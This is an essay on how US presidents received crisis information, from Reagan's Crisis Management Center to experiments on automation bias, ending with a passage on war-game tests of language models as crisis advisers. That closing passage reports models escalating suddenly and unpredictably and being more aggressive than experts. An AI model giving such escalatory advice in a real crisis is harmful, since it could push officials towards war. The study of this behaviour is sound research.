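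The second judgement could change what a president does even if the first stays the same. Suppose there was only a one in five chance that the fear was real. If the president wrongly assumed it was real, NATO might tone down an exercise, but if he wrongly assumed it was propaganda, the next exercise might start a war. In November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, had to make that choice without such guidance. He saw Soviet forces raising their alert and advised against raising the American one in reply. The board concluded that he had made the right decision on instinct.

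## The Reagan White House's crisis information system

In 1984, American analysts told President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. Their reports were among far more messages than any president could read. Richard Beal, the White House aide in charge of crisis information, thought the government spent billions of dollars collecting such material and almost nothing on helping a president understand it. He had been working on the problem since Reagan took office.

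Beal taught international relations at Brigham Young University before he joined Reagan's 1980 campaign as a political analyst and helped develop its Political Information System. According to the Reagan Library's guide to his papers, *Beal, Richard S.: Files, 1983-1984*, he became head of the White House Office of Planning and Evaluation in January 1981 and moved to the National Security Council staff in June 1983 to run crisis management support. He died in November 1984, after surgery.

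### The plan of August 1981

In March 1981 Beal formed a committee to improve how the White House handled information. Edward Zimmerman, on loan from a federal telecommunications agency, wrote its long-range plan under Beal's direction. The plan, in the Reagan Library's *Strategic Evaluation Memorandum #5, 6, 7 (2)*, mostly concerned domestic policy, whose staff had little equipment beyond telephones and typewriters.

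Zimmerman described a White House in which a decision could depend on how fast an adviser typed, how quickly he ran between buildings with the right paper, and whether he could clear a jammed photocopier. The president's executive office had about one computer terminal for every three employees, but the political staff had fewer per person than the career staff. The budget office had one terminal for every 2.5 people, while the White House Office, which housed most of the president's political aides, had one for every 3.9. Short-lived political offices had little time to get through the purchasing rules. Zimmerman also suspected that some career staff saw themselves as "information gatekeepers" who controlled access to the departments' data.

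Zimmerman dismissed the idea of a central data bank as antiquated, and the plan called for a network of systems instead. Each office would keep its own files and machines, and a shared cable would carry text, data and television pictures between them. Electronic mail would connect the White House with cabinet secretaries. A secretary's staff could write a policy paper on a word processor and send it over a telephone line. White House aides would check and shorten it, then combine it with other material. The senior advisers would then see a few pages on a screen, with perhaps several hundred more available if they had questions.

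White House staff would not be able to search the departments' computers. Zimmerman wanted to avoid any suspicion of "big brother", and he thought advisers rarely needed live data as long as answers reached them before they made a decision. The restriction protected the departments but also let them choose what to send.

The first stage would cost under $2 million, and enlarging the initial network would add less than $1 million. Extending the service to the whole executive office would add another $10 million to $30 million over five years. Zimmerman defended spending on displays by dividing the annual federal budget by the president's working time, which valued that time at about $100,000 a second. By that measure, a two-and-a-half-minute briefing costs $15 million. The calculation vividly illustrates how scarce a president's attention is, but it is not evidence that better screens lead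 to better decisions.

Zimmerman acknowledged that human judgement "must be supported, not replaced" and that information technology was "not going to solve the real problems faced by the Presidency". Those problems lay in how people managed policymaking, and Zimmerman thought it would be folly to install computers to change people's behaviour. Zimmerman wanted the White House to fit the machines to its existing habits and let its leaders decide later whether to use them to impose more order.

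Zimmerman expected that if everyone involved agreed, a president would know he had made the best possible decision. This is the weakest step in the plan. Advisers may all agree because they have read the same mistaken report, which is more likely when a network gives everyone the same report.

The plan also warns that information systems tend to change the balance of power. White House aides often suspected that a department was holding back data or hiding its weaknesses. Department officials feared that the aides would misread raw figures or use them for political ends. Both suspicions could be justified. Zimmerman hoped that clearly defined roles would prevent conflict, but whoever defined the roles would also decide who gained power.

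A similar dispute divided the White House itself. The armed forces had run presidents' electronic communications for more than a century and had the expertise, but often had to limit what they took on. The civilian Office of Administration had no comparable experience. Zimmerman wrote that no presidency had adequately dealt with this conflict, and made resolving it one of only two recommendations that needed a top-level decision.

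### From domestic policy to Project MEDUSA

A failed briefing helped persuade Reagan that he needed better support in crises. Beal described it in a 1984 talk to a Harvard seminar, reprinted in the collection *C3I* (Coakley, 1991). About a year and a half before the talk, General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had briefed Reagan on Lebanon by secure video from the Pentagon. Reagan could not see where Vessey was pointing on a map, and he was surprised to learn how far the military's rules of engagement limited him. He told his national security adviser, William Clark, that the situation was ridiculous. The video link worked, but Reagan lacked the background to follow the briefing.

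Richard Stilwell, a senior Pentagon official, told the same seminar in 1982 that the White House's crisis organisation under the vice president was "very embryonic" and had little strength.

The White House's *Crisis Information and Management System (CIMS)* (1983), also known as National Security Decision Directive 95 or NSDD-95, was the formal response. Reagan's staff issued it on 18 May 1983 and named the work Project MEDUSA. It was to serve three groups of officials:

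| Group | Its work |
|---|---|
| Special Situation Group | Reviewed information, developed options, made recommendations to the president and followed up his decisions |
| Crisis Pre-Planning Group | Prepared options for the president and the senior group, got agencies ready to act and managed the response from day to day |
| Terrorist Incident Working Group | Coordinated the response to terrorist attacks through a lead agency |

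If a coup endangered Americans abroad, the State Department would pass the embassy's reports to a new crisis facility at the White House, and the intelligence agencies would add what they knew about the plotters. Staff would combine the reports and put them on a screen. The pre-planning group would draft options, perhaps an evacuation or talks with the new rulers, and the senior group would take a recommendation to the president. After he decided, the system would carry coordinated instructions to the departments and bring back reports of their actions and the results.

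The first members of the network were the State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They were to have secure video conferences with the White House by October 1984. The departments of Energy, the Treasury, Justice and Transportation would follow.

The project had deadlines but little money of its own. The White House expected the first phase to fit within what the departments already planned to spend, and each department had to buy and run its own equipment. McNamara's WWMCCS had begun in much the same way. The Defense Department managed the work under a review group chaired by the national security adviser.

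The White House also wanted better analysis and better options, but it set no date for either. Nobody can schedule a good option for October the way a project office can schedule a video link. Beal told the Harvard seminar that most options did not originate in the White House and that departments seldom offered the president any unless he asked. By the time a set of options had passed up through the State Department, few were left. Faster links between the departments and the White House would not by themselves have produced more options.

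### The centre at work

Beal's Crisis Management Center occupied rooms in the Old Executive Office Building, next to the White House. *Crisis Management Center (CMC), NSC*, the Reagan Library's guide to the center's records, calls it a "second situation room" and dates it to 1982. But NSDD-95 gives July 1983 as the date the crisis facility would be available, so Beal probably began work in 1982 and had the full facility the following year.

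The Defense Department paid for much of the equipment, which may help explain why a plan for domestic policy led to a crisis centre. Beal said that the law provided for communications support to the president as commander-in-chief but not as chief executive or party leader, and that presidents had to go "hat in hand" for anything else.

The White House already had a Situation Room, which Kennedy set up after the Bay of Pigs. *A National Nerve Center*, by Donley, O'Leary and Montgomery, describes its work as supplying current intelligence and supporting the staff in crises, with teams on watch around the clock. Beal's centre, which was meant to support analysis, added computers, communications equipment and meeting space. His staff kept files on places where trouble might break out. Every day they reviewed more than 170 of these files and asked what could surprise them.

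The Iran-Iraq War shows how heavily information had to be condensed for the president. In 1984 the White House received about 600 messages a day on the war, including summaries from at least nine sources. Beal expected to get one to two and a half minutes with the president. If a typical message had 200 words, the day's total was 120,000. A briefer speaking at 150 words a minute could say 375 words in two and a half minutes, or about one word for every 320 received.

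Beal wanted to replace much of the text with rapid sequences of maps and pictures, and imagined a president touching the screen for more detail. He admitted that this was "a wish list more than an accomplished fact".

Beal's best example of useful analysis concerned Chad, where Libyan forces had recently invaded the north. His staff needed to know where the roads and oases were, and took about two days to find an American who could tell them, a military officer who had served with the French in Africa. The officer's answers suggested that neither Chad's friends nor the Libyans could easily supply an army across the empty middle of the country. If nobody resisted the Libyans in the north, Chad would in effect split in two, and the Americans decided to try to prevent that.

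This is the clearest case in Beal's talk of information shaping policy. The information came more from one officer's memory than from the centre's computers, although a good file on Chad would have saved two days. It also did little to inform the president directly. The National Security Council staff had already decided that Reagan needed to play only a limited part, mainly speaking to the French president if necessary. A State Department official ran the American response.

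The centre's records cover many other crises of the period, including Lebanon, the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner, the American invasion of Grenada and several hijackings. There are 23 folders on the *Achille Lauro*, an Italian cruise ship that Palestinian gunmen seized in October 1985. Other folders concern an "Automated Console for Executives" and the World Event Interaction Survey, which had supplied data for DARPA's warning system. The folder titles are evidence of what the staff collected, but a thick file on a hijacking could equally have come from staff advising the president, keeping him informed or assembling the record afterwards.

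The centre also gained a political role. According to the library's guide, the centre's conference area served as a parallel situation room where important National Security Council meetings took place, and Michael Donley, one of Beal's successors, greatly expanded the centre's power. In 1985 the White House merged the centre and the Situation Room into a new White House Situation Support Staff. The Reagan Library holds closed files on NSDD-95 dated 1986, so some work under the directive probably continued after the merger.

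### What Beal thought presidents lacked

Beal believed that the scarcest resource in a crisis was synthesis, meaning the combination of military, political, economic and other information into one account that a president could act on. He doubted that 20 people in the country had the training to do it. He thought specialists knew every fact about a country but often didn't understand what the facts meant as a whole. When a student asked how to teach people to do better, Beal said he would have to disappoint him.

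He also thought American officials failed to analyse their own country. The State Department had no bureau for the United States, and a paper on the Persian Gulf could recommend a policy that Congress would never allow. During the planning for Grenada, the aides who dealt with Congress were deliberately told nothing. The centre collected many opinion surveys but, judging by the folder titles, most were of foreign publics.

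The people attending crisis meetings kept changing. Beal said that three successive meetings might each involve ten people and have fewer than three in common. The official who knew most about Iran briefed a superior, who briefed another superior, who went to see the president. Beal defended part of this arrangement, because someone at the table had to be able to commit a department's money and people, and the expert could not. But a mistake made in one of these briefings may reach the president with nobody present who can recognise it.

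Beal's most original argument was that drastic summaries work when everyone has the same goal. He had watched pilots land on an aircraft carrier at night. They ignored nearly everything around them and kept their eyes on a set of lights, nicknamed "the meatball", that showed whether they were approaching at the right angle. The lights were enough because everyone wanted to get the aircraft down. In a crisis, Beal said, a government often has no settled goals and works them out from what it has already done. He thought this had happened in Lebanon.

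If that is right, nobody can summarise a crisis neutrally. An aide who thinks American troops are in Lebanon to support its government will report on the government's strength, while one who mainly wants to get the troops home safely will report on attacks against them. Both summaries may be accurate, but they support different decisions. Zimmerman's plan treated filtering as a stage between gathering information and presenting it, and Beal's argument implies that much of the decision could be made at that stage.

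Beal therefore distrusted confident advice. He kept a record of advisers who told the president that a plan would work, and treated such certainty as a warning sign. He also thought a superpower should act slowly in every crisis short of a nuclear exchange. After Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union within 24 hours of learning that the aircraft was down. Beal did not dispute the accusation, but he thought its speed had caught the Soviet leaders unprepared and pushed them into a denial that they later had to abandon. He may have blamed speed too much, since a secretive government might have denied the attack anyway.

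Officials can follow this advice and still address Bloomfield's complaint that Americans dealt with small wars too late, when fewer options remained, if they investigate early and commit themselves late. Beal's daily review of possible trouble spots helped them investigate early. Committing late depends on the president's patience, and a system that delivers news faster may increase the pressure on him to respond.

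### Analysis or faster communication

This evidence suggests that the computers and networks mainly gave the president faster and better-presented communication. The centre also produced analysis, but people did most of it by reading and arguing, as they had in Chile's emergency centre in 1972. None of these accounts names a decision that Reagan made differently because of the centre. Later memories of the period's technology also emphasise communication. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Situation Room*, a review of a history of the room, credits secure video conferences and email with revolutionising crisis management.

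Computers of the time also handled questions poorly if their designers had not expected them. General Robert Marsh, who ran the Air Force's development command, told the Harvard seminar about a demonstration of a new purchasing database. When he asked for his seven biggest cost overruns, he learned that his staff had no program to find them. The questions a president asks in a crisis are harder to predict than questions about contracts.

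Some officials doubted that better communication would help. Stuart Branch, who ran communications at the State Department, expected to move more information faster than ever and feared that this would only frustrate decision-makers. One ambassador had complained to him about getting his own embassy's reports back by way of Washington and the Pentagon.

Fast links are most useful when a president already knows what he needs to find out. For example, he can use a secure line to learn within minutes whether an evacuation has begun. Such links help much less when he does not yet understand the situation he is asking about, as was true of Reagan in the Lebanon briefing.

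### Who controls what the president sees

Beal called the White House "the hollow center" because it had so little equipment and staff of its own for handling information. When he arrived in 1981, his large office contained no technology, though he had had much more at his university. He believed the departments preferred it that way, since a president who depends on them for facts is easier to keep "at bay". Anthony Oettinger, who ran the seminar, pointed out that this also affected checks and balances. If the White House can do its own analysis, the departments can't manipulate it as easily, but they and Congress also have more trouble correcting it.

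Departments defended their position in several ways. Beal often heard officials tell the president that he could not use some intelligence resource because it belonged to the director of central intelligence, even though the director worked for the president. Bobby Inman, then head of the National Security Agency, said in 1980 that the Joint Chiefs disliked discussing their detailed plans with other departments. Presidents and secretaries of state also kept news of negotiations from the Pentagon. Inman attributed this more to fear of leaks than to distrust, and warned that a small group is more likely to overlook something essential. He thought such secrecy had seriously harmed the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980.

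Military commanders guarded information partly to stop presidents from giving orders directly to troops. Stilwell commanded American forces in Korea in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone. During the *Mayaguez* operation a year earlier, his deputy had seen officials in Washington confuse everyone by trying to talk directly to men on the ground. As the Americans prepared their response to the killings, Stilwell told his superiors that he had looked at all the equipment and could not possibly connect them to anyone below his own headquarters. On the day of the response, officials in Washington could question and advise him by secure conference, but none did. Stilwell did not mind leaders asking his subordinates for information, but he did not want them giving those subordinates orders.

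Beal thought withholding information from presidents usually backfired. President Johnson had followed the Vietnam War from the White House in such detail that he moved units on a model of the battlefield. Beal believed that a president without a clear overall picture will make the decisions he has facts for, which will be tactical. This is plausible, but Beal conceded that Johnson was inclined to meddle anyway, and a better summary might not have stopped him.

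Presidents could also bypass the analysts. William Colby, a former CIA director, had seen a president take raw reports straight from the cable line in a crisis, when an analyst's judgement was most valuable. His answer was to circulate analysis widely beforehand, so that a president would already know something about the subject when an alarming cable arrived.

The centre gave Beal and his colleagues some of the power he criticised the departments for holding. The staff who cut 600 messages to a few hundred words decided what Reagan would hear about the Gulf that day, and he had no time to check what they had left out. They could also influence whether an issue reached him at all. Beal described the president's attention as the White House's only asset, and getting an issue in front of him as the "number one game in Washington". National security issues had an advantage because the national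 security adviser had time with the president every day and, as far as Beal knew, no domestic adviser ever had.

By 1984 David McManis, a former Situation Room official who had commented on Zimmerman's draft, was the intelligence agencies' senior officer for warning. He told the seminar that for years experts had revised each national estimate until nobody objected to it and it had little meaning. The agencies had since begun to publish dissenting views and alternative scenarios. This gave a president some protection against a single filter, provided that the dissent was still included after the material was cut to two and a half minutes.

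## Experiments on over-reliance and information overload

Reagan's staff had to cut some 600 messages a day on the Iran-Iraq War to a briefing of about two minutes. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She argued that American officials had plenty of evidence of Japan's intentions before the attack of December 1941, but that it did not stand out among a much larger number of reports that were false, trivial or about somewhere else. She called the useful clues signals and the rest noise, and pointed out that they are far easier to tell apart after the event, when everyone knows which reports mattered.

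In the foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" instead. He thought fixating on a few familiar threats was more dangerous than misreading the clues.

An official who puts the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 1 in 10,000 may receive a perfectly clear signal that is 50 times as likely if a raid is coming as if it is not. The official's estimate should then rise to about 1 in 200, which is still easy to ignore. From a starting estimate of 1 in 100, the same signal would raise it to about 1 in 3. A system that removes noise therefore helps mainly those who already take the danger seriously. It can even make things worse if the staff who run it pass on only what their superiors expect to hear about.

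### Too much to read

Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, made a similar complaint about companies. He accepted that managers lacked some information they should have had, but thought they suffered more from too much irrelevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulating among managers, and he himself received 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. He wanted information systems to concentrate on filtration, which removes irrelevant material, and condensation, which shortens the rest.

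Ackoff and his colleagues tested condensation on a small scale. Writers cut eight research articles, four good and four poor, to two-thirds and then one-third of their length by deleting words. They also wrote an abstract of each. Graduate students read one version or another and took exams that the original authors had set. Those who read the one-third version did as well as those who read the full article. Students who read only the abstract did worse than the other students on the good articles but better on the poor ones.

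Judging by the design, only 16 students took part, and Ackoff said the sample was too small for general conclusions. The cuts were also milder than those at the White House, where Beal's staff had room for about one word in every 320 they received. A president's briefing is therefore more like the abstracts, which lost something when the original was good.

Ackoff also doubted that designers could find out what managers needed by asking them. At one oil company, marketing managers named almost 70 factors that might predict a petrol station's sales. Researchers added about half as many again and found that some 35 were statistically significant. Another team then made better predictions from one factor, the flow of traffic. Ackoff argued that the less people understand a problem, the more variables they ask for. The KGB's 292 indicators for RYAN fit that pattern.

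Better communication did not always help either. In a simplified version of a real department store, the sales department asked for more stock than it expected to sell, because running out would hurt its results. The purchasing department knew this and bought less. When sales learned of the cut, it raised the price, so purchasing cut its order again. If this had continued, the store would have ended up buying and selling nothing. Managers prevented this by forbidding the two departments to communicate. Government departments with conflicting aims could react to one another's plans in the same way.

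The economist Herbert Simon observed in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new computer or office reduces how much people have to read only if it takes over more of their reading than it adds. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) quotes a related point from the economist Martin Shubik, that the best information system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data.

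A program that condenses 600 cables into one page is useful by Simon's test, provided the page is accurate and the official stops reading the cables. The program makes information overload worse if it instead adds 20 options with a page of argument for each.

Simon thought people could protect themselves against persuasive arguments. His father had taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, which gave him until the next day to find the flaw in the argument, but an official in a crisis may not have that long.

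### Decisions under stress

In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than 100 studies for DARPA to find out what officials could learn about crises from psychology and sociology. They condensed the findings into 81 propositions and judged 15 areas of knowledge solid enough to guide policy.

According to this review, people who feel short of time consider fewer alternatives, tend to decide before they have to, and are more likely to choose wrongly. Stress distorts how they see the situation. Information increases sharply in a crisis, so people discard some of it and fail to connect new reports with decisions already made. Established groups handle crises better than groups assembled for the occasion. The White House Beal described lacked this advantage because the people at its crisis meetings kept changing.

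The standard of proof was modest. A proposition needed support from at least two sound studies and some link with real decisions, but seeming "intuitively applicable" to those decisions was enough. Much of the evidence therefore came from people who were not making decisions about war.

Shapiro and Gilbert also listed questions that research had not settled. Some stress improves performance, but nobody had identified the point at which it starts to do harm. It was also unclear how groups adjust to overload. A staff that discards half its messages may be losing vital information or sensibly ignoring noise, and researchers can't tell which from the number of messages discarded.

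The evidence is therefore stronger on shortage of time than on quantity of information. Shapiro and Gilbert advised diagnosing a crisis early and doing everything possible to extend the time before a decision. A machine that saves an hour of reading could help, but only if officials use that hour to think or to check its output.

### Following the machine

Managers may not check a computer system at all. Ackoff described a company division that had spent about $2 million on computers to control its stock and wanted to replace them with machines costing several times as much. The chairman felt unable to judge the request and asked Ackoff for help. Within a day, Ackoff found that the maximum stock level had been confused with the reorder level in the program. The system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. Ackoff's questions were simple, but managers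 had felt too ignorant of computers to ask them.

Psychologists later measured such over-reliance, which they called automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a simple flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right.

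The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The averages below come from Skitka's report, except the figure marked "about", which follows from the totals.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
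| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake.

The aid still improved the total score. It prevented about 11 mistakes on the 88 ordinary events and caused about six on the other 12. That is a net benefit if all mistakes do equal damage, but a net harm if a mistake the aid causes does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as one it prevents. A president might easily be in the second situation, because a system that prevents many small staff mistakes could also contribute to one disastrous decision.

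The students relied on the aid too much even though they thought it less accurate than it was. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when both its announcements and its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Asking officials whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it.

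In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member to help monitor the instruments made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they had to verify everything. Teaching them specifically about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unreported events. The result for two-person crews is discouraging for governments that rely on a second official to catch a machine's mistakes before signing off, though the second student also had multiplication problems to do and may have been less attentive than a colleague with no other task.

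Professional pilots also relied too heavily on warning messages. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire message on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards they wrote that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

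### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a much larger sample on a security task: 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after they had given theirs, and they could change it. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its answer was right.

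The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, experience and general familiarity. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

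The pattern is plausible, but the evidence about experts comes from few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because a person who switches may be correcting a mistake. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among them, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent with greater background in AI.

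Confidence also affected how often people followed AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. Participants could judge their ability from the practice rounds, but ministers rarely get such clear feedback on their judgement in crises, so their confidence may be a poor guide to when they should take advice.

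### Officers who trust AI too little

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent.

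The rejection figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But their total of 516 is close to the number of all easier trials with an AI adviser, which should be about 524, given 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The scoring would have counted these as rejections of good advice because the cadet had no reason to switch.

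The difference in over-reliance between the two groups looks sounder. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after allowing for the cadets' much better performance during practice. Military training may explain the remaining difference, but the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. The cadets also paid attention to evidence of an adviser's quality, switching almost twice as often for one that had been extensively tested as for one still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

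*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides stronger evidence of distrust. The researchers built a close copy of a real AI system for recommending military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow a machine's advice, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

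Reluctance to rely on the machine can be reasonable, however. An officer may agree that it is usually right and still want a human analyst's word before approving a strike that could kill many bystanders. Oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues.

Both too little and too much reliance on automated systems have contributed to deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile in 2003, in which operators' habit of relying on automated settings contributed to three deaths.

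The adviser in the West Point experiment was called an "AI algorithm", and the Israeli experiment used a targeting aid. Neither account describes a language model. People could over-rely more on a language model because it can defend its recommendation in fluent prose. Its wrong answers may also look as reasonable as its right ones, and users have no physical feature, such as a wing shape, to check. A more accurate adviser may make its users less careful. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

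Some military trials test a machine's output before testing how it affects users. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Air Force experiment in which six AI tools generated courses of action. The officer in charge said none was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that producing options was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out. Such an experiment can assess the quality of the options, but it can't show whether a tired commander would notice a bad one.

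### When should an official overrule the adviser?

An ideal official would follow good advice and reject bad advice. The benefit of doing so can be calculated for a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the official answers 70 per cent correctly and the adviser 85 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the official is no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is wrong than when the adviser is right.

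The official and the adviser are both right on 595 of the 1,000 questions (0.70 × 0.85). Only the adviser is right on 255, only the official on 105, and both are wrong on 45. An official who always defers to the adviser scores 85 per cent. One who could always tell who was right would miss only the 45 questions that both get wrong, and score 95.5 per cent.

That score is very hard to reach. The two disagree on 360 questions, and the adviser is right on 71 per cent of those. An official who picks the right side in 60 per cent of the disagreements scores 81 per cent overall, which is worse than always deferring. Overruling this adviser raises the score only if the official can tell who is right in more than 71 per cent of the disagreements. An official might manage that with private information, such as a recent talk with the foreign leader, but probably not with a general feeling that the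 adviser's answer leaves something out.

Skitka's students scored 88.7 with an aid that was right on 88 events, about what they would have scored by simply following it. Checking the gauges and map could have brought them close to 100.

The calculation changes if the official and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. In the table below, each is as accurate as before, and only the overlap between their errors differs.

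| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Adviser errs only when the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 650 | 700 |
| Only the official right | 105 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the adviser right | 255 | 200 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 100 | 150 |
| Best possible score | 95.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Right when they agree | 93% | 87% | 82% |

In the last column the official's judgement adds nothing, because the official never catches one of the adviser's mistakes. An official who finds that the adviser agrees can be 93 per cent confident of being right if their errors are independent, but only 82 per cent confident if their errors are fully shared, although the official will probably feel just as reassured.

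Shared errors are likely when the policymaker and the system rely on the same false intelligence report. They may also become more common as people use language models for everyday work. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described by Defense One (2026), wide use of these models can make their users think more alike. A minister whose staff wrote the briefing with one model does not really get an independent second opinion by asking the same model.

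The example also assumes that the official knows the adviser's accuracy, which is unrealistic for crises. If an adviser had been right in 17 of 20 past crises, or 85 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 62 to 97 per cent, so the official could not rule out being the better judge. The accuracy may also be unstable, since research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that rewording a crisis question, or asking it again, can change a model's decision.

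### From students and pilots to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not "elites working in the White House". This justifies their sample for that task but is also a good reason not to apply their percentages to a president. The students and cadets had little at stake beyond course credit. Every question in these experiments also had a correct answer, whereas a president deciding whether an adversary is bluffing has no gauge that is always right.

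The loss of vigilance probably carries over to senior policymakers. It appeared in students who had been warned and in pilots who knew the correct procedure, so neither ignorance nor inexperience fully explains it. Heads of government also have less time to check their information than most people. But they usually see a machine's output after someone else has summarised it, so the errors of omission that matter most may occur among action officers and analysts. For example, if a model leaves a country off a list of trouble spots and no analyst notices, the president will have no reason to ask about it.

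Senior officials may tend to trust algorithms too little. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which older people and experts in a field were often more averse to algorithms, although more educated people were more accepting. An experienced foreign minister could therefore dismiss advice presented as a machine's but accept the same advice in a paper that a trusted aide wrote using the machine.

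Most of these experiments tested people alone, but leaders also decide in groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a foreign-policy experiment by Carly Wayne and colleagues in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, then revised their views less after receiving new information. If cabinets behave the same way, a machine's advice will have the most influence before the first meeting, when officials are still forming a view of the adversary and have had the least time to check the advice.

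## Tests of language models as crisis advisers

Since 2023, researchers have tested what language models recommend when a government is choosing whether to threaten, strike or back down. These choices have no known correct answer, unlike the questions in the experiments on over-reliance. In most of the tests, the model plays a leader and picks an action from a list. In a few, it advises a government that makes the decision itself.

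Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each run eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

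*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game with the opposite result. In December 2023, George Mason University gave the same crisis over Taiwan to GPT-4 and to a group of people playing the Deputies Committee, the second-ranking officials of the National Security Council. The people threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 kept proposing high-level talks. The team playing China backed down against the people but attacked two outlying islands against GPT-4. This is weak evidence that caution invites attack, because there was only one game and the players on the China team were Americans who had overheard some of the human committee's discussions.

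The game provides more evidence about option generation. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human committee had not considered. The players said afterwards that if their staff or an AI assistant had raised such ideas, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, and the staff did not ask them again.

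### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, is the best-known newer test. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

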